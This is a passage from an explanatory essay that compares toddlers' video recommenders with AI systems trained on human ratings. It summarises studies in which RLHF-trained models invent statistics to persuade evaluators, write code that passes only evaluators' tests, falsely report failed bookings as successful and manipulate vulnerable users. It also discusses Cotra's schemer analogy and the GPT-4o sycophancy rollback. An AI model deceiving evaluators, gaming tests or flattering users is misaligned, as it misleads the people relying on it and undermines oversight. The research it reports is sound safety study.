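They also point out that a platform can audit its results for a group without feeding the measurements back to the algorithm, which reduces the risk from Goodhart's law. If YouTube surveyed a few thousand parents each month about crying and bedtimes but didn't rank videos by the answers, the recommender and the videomakers would have little chance to exploit them. YouTube could then use the survey to check whether a change to the ranking had made evenings worse. Parents would still misjudge some effects, and slow ones would be easy to miss.

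Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Recommending With, Not For*, arguing that the people a recommender affects should help design it. They say users now influence a system mostly through behavior that its designers have chosen to measure. In their proposal, users and others would help choose the goals and measures. In the fullest version, these participants would have as much say as the designers over whether to release the system.

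Ekstrand and colleagues' closest example to toddlers' viewing again involves teachers. In earlier interviews by some of the same researchers, teachers looking for nonfiction for their pupils said that ordinary search engines often missed what they needed or led them to paywalls. They wanted to filter texts by reading level and match them to the curriculum and pupils' interests. Ekstrand and colleagues think teachers should help set the system's objectives as well as its layout, because teachers know what their classes need. Parents and childcare workers could do the same for toddlers' videos.

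Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work of adapting the proposed methods to recommenders remains to be done. They also acknowledge that even experienced designers can struggle to interpret the measurements, and that a company's need for revenue may conflict with sharing power. Robin Burke and Maria Soledad Pera helped write both papers, so the two aren't independent.

A toddler can't join a design team, so adults with interests of their own would have to speak for her. A father who wants an hour of peace and a pediatrician who wants the child in bed by seven could both claim to represent her. Separate measures would show their disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the father's hour against the child's sleep.

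## What does the case show about AI trained on feedback from people who cannot judge?

When a toddler can't judge a video, an adult can at least try to judge it for her. Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings sometimes need judgements that few adults can make reliably, and it is less obvious who could judge in their place.

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of answers, and developers build a reward model that predicts the ratings, then train the chatbot to give answers that score higher. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer is right, whether a person approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. For a toddler watching videos, the equivalents are her welfare, her viewing behavior, and the recommender's prediction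 of that behavior. More data improves the prediction but doesn't make her behavior a better measure of her welfare.

In both cases, the system earns its reward from an evaluator who can't reliably tell good output from output that merely appeals. Suppose a chatbot gets a share c of its answers right, and people approve a share h of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

approval rate = c × h + (1 − c) × f

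If half of a chatbot's answers are right (c), and people approve 80% of the right answers (h) and 40% of the wrong ones (f), they approve 60% of all answers. Training could raise this to 70% by making three-quarters of the answers right. It could also do so without improving accuracy, by making the wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 60% of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened. If people approved right and wrong answers equally often, making more answers right wouldn't raise the approval rate. Similarly, if a toddler watches good and poor videos for equally long, recommending better videos won't increase viewing time.

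### Why evaluators fail

Sometimes the evaluator isn't paying attention. In the invented session, two videos were each credited with a full view while the girl played with blocks, her back to the screen. If such errors are equally common for good and bad videos, they make a ranking noisier without biasing it, and a platform could reduce them by checking that someone is looking.

An evaluator can also pay close attention and still lack the competence to judge. A two-year-old may follow every moment of a video of hands unwrapping chocolate eggs, but she can't know whether it is doing her any good, however carefully she watches.

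The system may also have shaped the preferences it later measures. The 18-month-olds who looked longer at a familiar cartoon were attentive and had a real preference, but that preference came from what the experimenters had shown them. The experimenters could tell because they had varied which cartoon each child saw. A platform that shows everyone what they already seem to like has no such comparison.

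These failures can occur together, but they need different fixes. Paying people to concentrate can make them attentive, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. An expert who concentrates may still have tastes she acquired from the system.

### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, uses an older child to illustrate a problem with AI training. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult to turn to inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can judge the candidates only by an interview or a work trial.

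Some candidates, whom Cotra calls Saints, really want to look after the child's interests. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or follow instructions to the letter. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it.

The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but would pick whichever plan sounded best to an eight-year-old. The candidate whose decisions most resembled the child's own would run the company as an eight-year-old would. In a trial period, a Sycophant or a Schemer could perform as well as a Saint. By the time the child is old enough to see the mistake, the money and the power to fix it may be gone.

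The child stands for the people training a powerful AI model, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches through many possible models for one that performs well. Developers mostly judge a model by its behavior, because they can't easily read its inner workings. The analogy is meant to show that an examiner can't tell from a good test performance why the candidate did well, especially when the candidate understands the test better than the examiner. Cotra says the analogy is imperfect and only conveys intuitions. She reports that AI optimists tend to find it too anthropomorphic, because they expect models to act more like tools than like employees with plans.

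A recommender that ranks videos by toddlers' watch time resembles the Sycophant, since it favors whatever holds the child's attention now. Nothing in the toddler's case resembles the Schemer. A toddler also usually has a trusted adult nearby, while Cotra assumes that her child has none, and that assumption matters at least as much as the child's age.

### Training a model to convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at persuading people than at being right. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

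Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
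|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but accuracy barely changed. The readers had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time. After one of the training runs, they were wrong more often than that.

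The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

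The readers and programmers seem to have been unable to judge the answers in the time they had. Inattention doesn't explain the results, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answer. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, therefore probably caused the earlier problem.

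These evaluators' judgements were informative, unlike the toddler's signal in the worked model. In the programming task, their verdicts correlated with correctness at 0.49. The experiment is closer to the familiar kind of Goodhart failure, in which a fairly good measure gets worse as a system optimizes it. If that can happen with paid adults, a signal that starts out much weaker deserves even less trust.

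The models were small even for 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. A stronger model would be right more often, so persuasive errors would add less to its reward, but its errors might also be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators with more or less skill, or give evaluators more time.

### When only a few users are easy to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies have good reason to use these ratings, which are free and help tailor answers to each person. The researchers took a small chatbot that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from other language models, which played the users. Recommender systems commonly go through the same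 cycle of use and retraining.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs, and the trained chatbot encouraged them.

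In a third simulation, users asked a chatbot whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In the simulation, those users had a good experience, so they gave higher ratings later in the conversation. This is the closest match to a system that shapes its own evaluator, though Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

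It was also unrealistic for every user to reward harmful encouragement. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-like setting with only 2% of users easy to sway, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Similarly, a platform that checked only its average satisfaction score could miss a problem confined to toddlers.

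Adding safety examples to the training or using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward this behavior. It does show that a chatbot can learn to single out vulnerable users if enough of them reward the behavior.

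More recent papers report sycophancy in a wide range of models. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and showed that people's ratings tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), a 2025 study found that models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Another study found that models would support either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. Findings about how models behave are weaker evidence that ratings caused the behavior than a comparison of models before and after training.

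*Semantic Reward Collapse* explains this with the hypothesis that people may give a bad rating because an answer is wrong or because it makes them uncomfortable, and that training combines both into one reward. A toddler's crying is ambiguous in much the same way.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had this problem with real users. It finished releasing an update to its GPT‑4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

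The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has published no test that separates the effects of these changes.

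Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

These users were adults who knew what the buttons meant. They could tell whether an answer pleased them, but rating one answer at a time is a poor way to judge whether constant agreement is good for you. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, over the weekend when it realized the update had gone wrong. Adults can notice and complain about a pattern they helped to reward, but a two-year-old can't complain that her videos have been getting worse, so someone else has to notice.

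### What adult evaluators can do

Developers can train adult raters, pay them for accuracy, give them tools and ask for their reasons, none of which is possible with a toddler. Wen and colleagues took most of these steps. Their evaluators practiced on warm-up examples, the readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programmers could test the code. The evaluators still approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

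Asking readers for their reasons helped the researchers understand what had gone wrong. One reader said that the statement and statistics supported the answer, but the model had made up the statistics. A developer who reads such comments can look for invented statistics elsewhere.

More time would probably have helped too. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people could judge these questions. They just couldn't do it reliably in three minutes with a persuasive argument in front of them. A company can often fix that kind of failure by spending more money, but extra time wouldn't enable a toddler to judge how a video affects her vocabulary.

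Other AI systems can help people judge an answer by criticizing it, breaking it into smaller parts or debating it. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these methods hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Chatbots are a harder case than recommenders in one respect, because a recommender picks from videos that already exist, while a chatbot can write an answer to suit the person judging it. As models improve, they may also produce work that experts struggle to assess even with unlimited time.

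### Proofs that a computer can check

Some work can be checked without relying on anyone's approval. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A confident tone or an invented citation can't help a proof pass, because the check fails if any step doesn't follow from the others.

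The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. This single incident is weak evidence that formal checks catch errors that readers miss.

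Even in mathematics, these checks cover only part of the work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, and that this check can't establish whether a result is new or important. Infobae reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that proofs of this kind are hard to confirm without expert review.

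People also have to check that the formal proof matches the claim. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. The computer therefore hadn't verified the argument people were reading. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

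Most of what people ask chatbots for can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody can formally define good advice about a marriage or a kind reply to a frightened user. A model can also learn to pass a partial check without doing the task well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on two simple tests produced code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Similarly, a platform could automatically check that a toddler's video is short and contains no gunfire, but a video could pass both checks and do the child no good.

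So checkable tasks are an exception, and they matter more as more AI work involves code and mathematics. But they don't help much with tasks whose quality depends on someone's welfare or values, where developers are most likely to fall back on asking people what they liked.

### How much this bears on catastrophic risk

Cotra worries that powerful models could end up making most of the important decisions with little regard for what people value. The toddler's case supports one part of her argument, that a system can earn high scores from an evaluator without serving that evaluator's interests, even if nobody intends this. More data of the same kind won't necessarily reveal the problem, because behavior alone isn't enough to determine what someone wants, let alone what is good for them.

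But this part of the argument isn't very controversial. Bayes' rule shows how far the case should change anyone's mind about catastrophe:

odds of catastrophe after = odds before × P(case | catastrophe likely) / P(case | catastrophe unlikely)

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely would still expect a two-year-old's watch time to be a poor guide to the child's welfare. If they would have predicted this case about as well as someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the case hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe. The case is also extreme, because toddlers are among the least competent evaluators a commercial system could have.

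The optimists and pessimists Cotra describes disagree mainly about whether advanced models will have long-term goals, whether training will tend to find honest models, and whether AI systems can keep each other in check. We can learn almost nothing about these questions from a video recommender. It isn't more capable than the father, and he can end the session by shutting the cover. In Cotra's analogy, the danger comes from giving a Sycophant or a Schemer power that the child can't take back.

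People also disagree about whether developers will be able to fix such problems as they arise. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which supports the optimists, but the flattery was obvious enough for people to notice. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled just as their evaluators were, in which case nobody would know there was a problem to fix.
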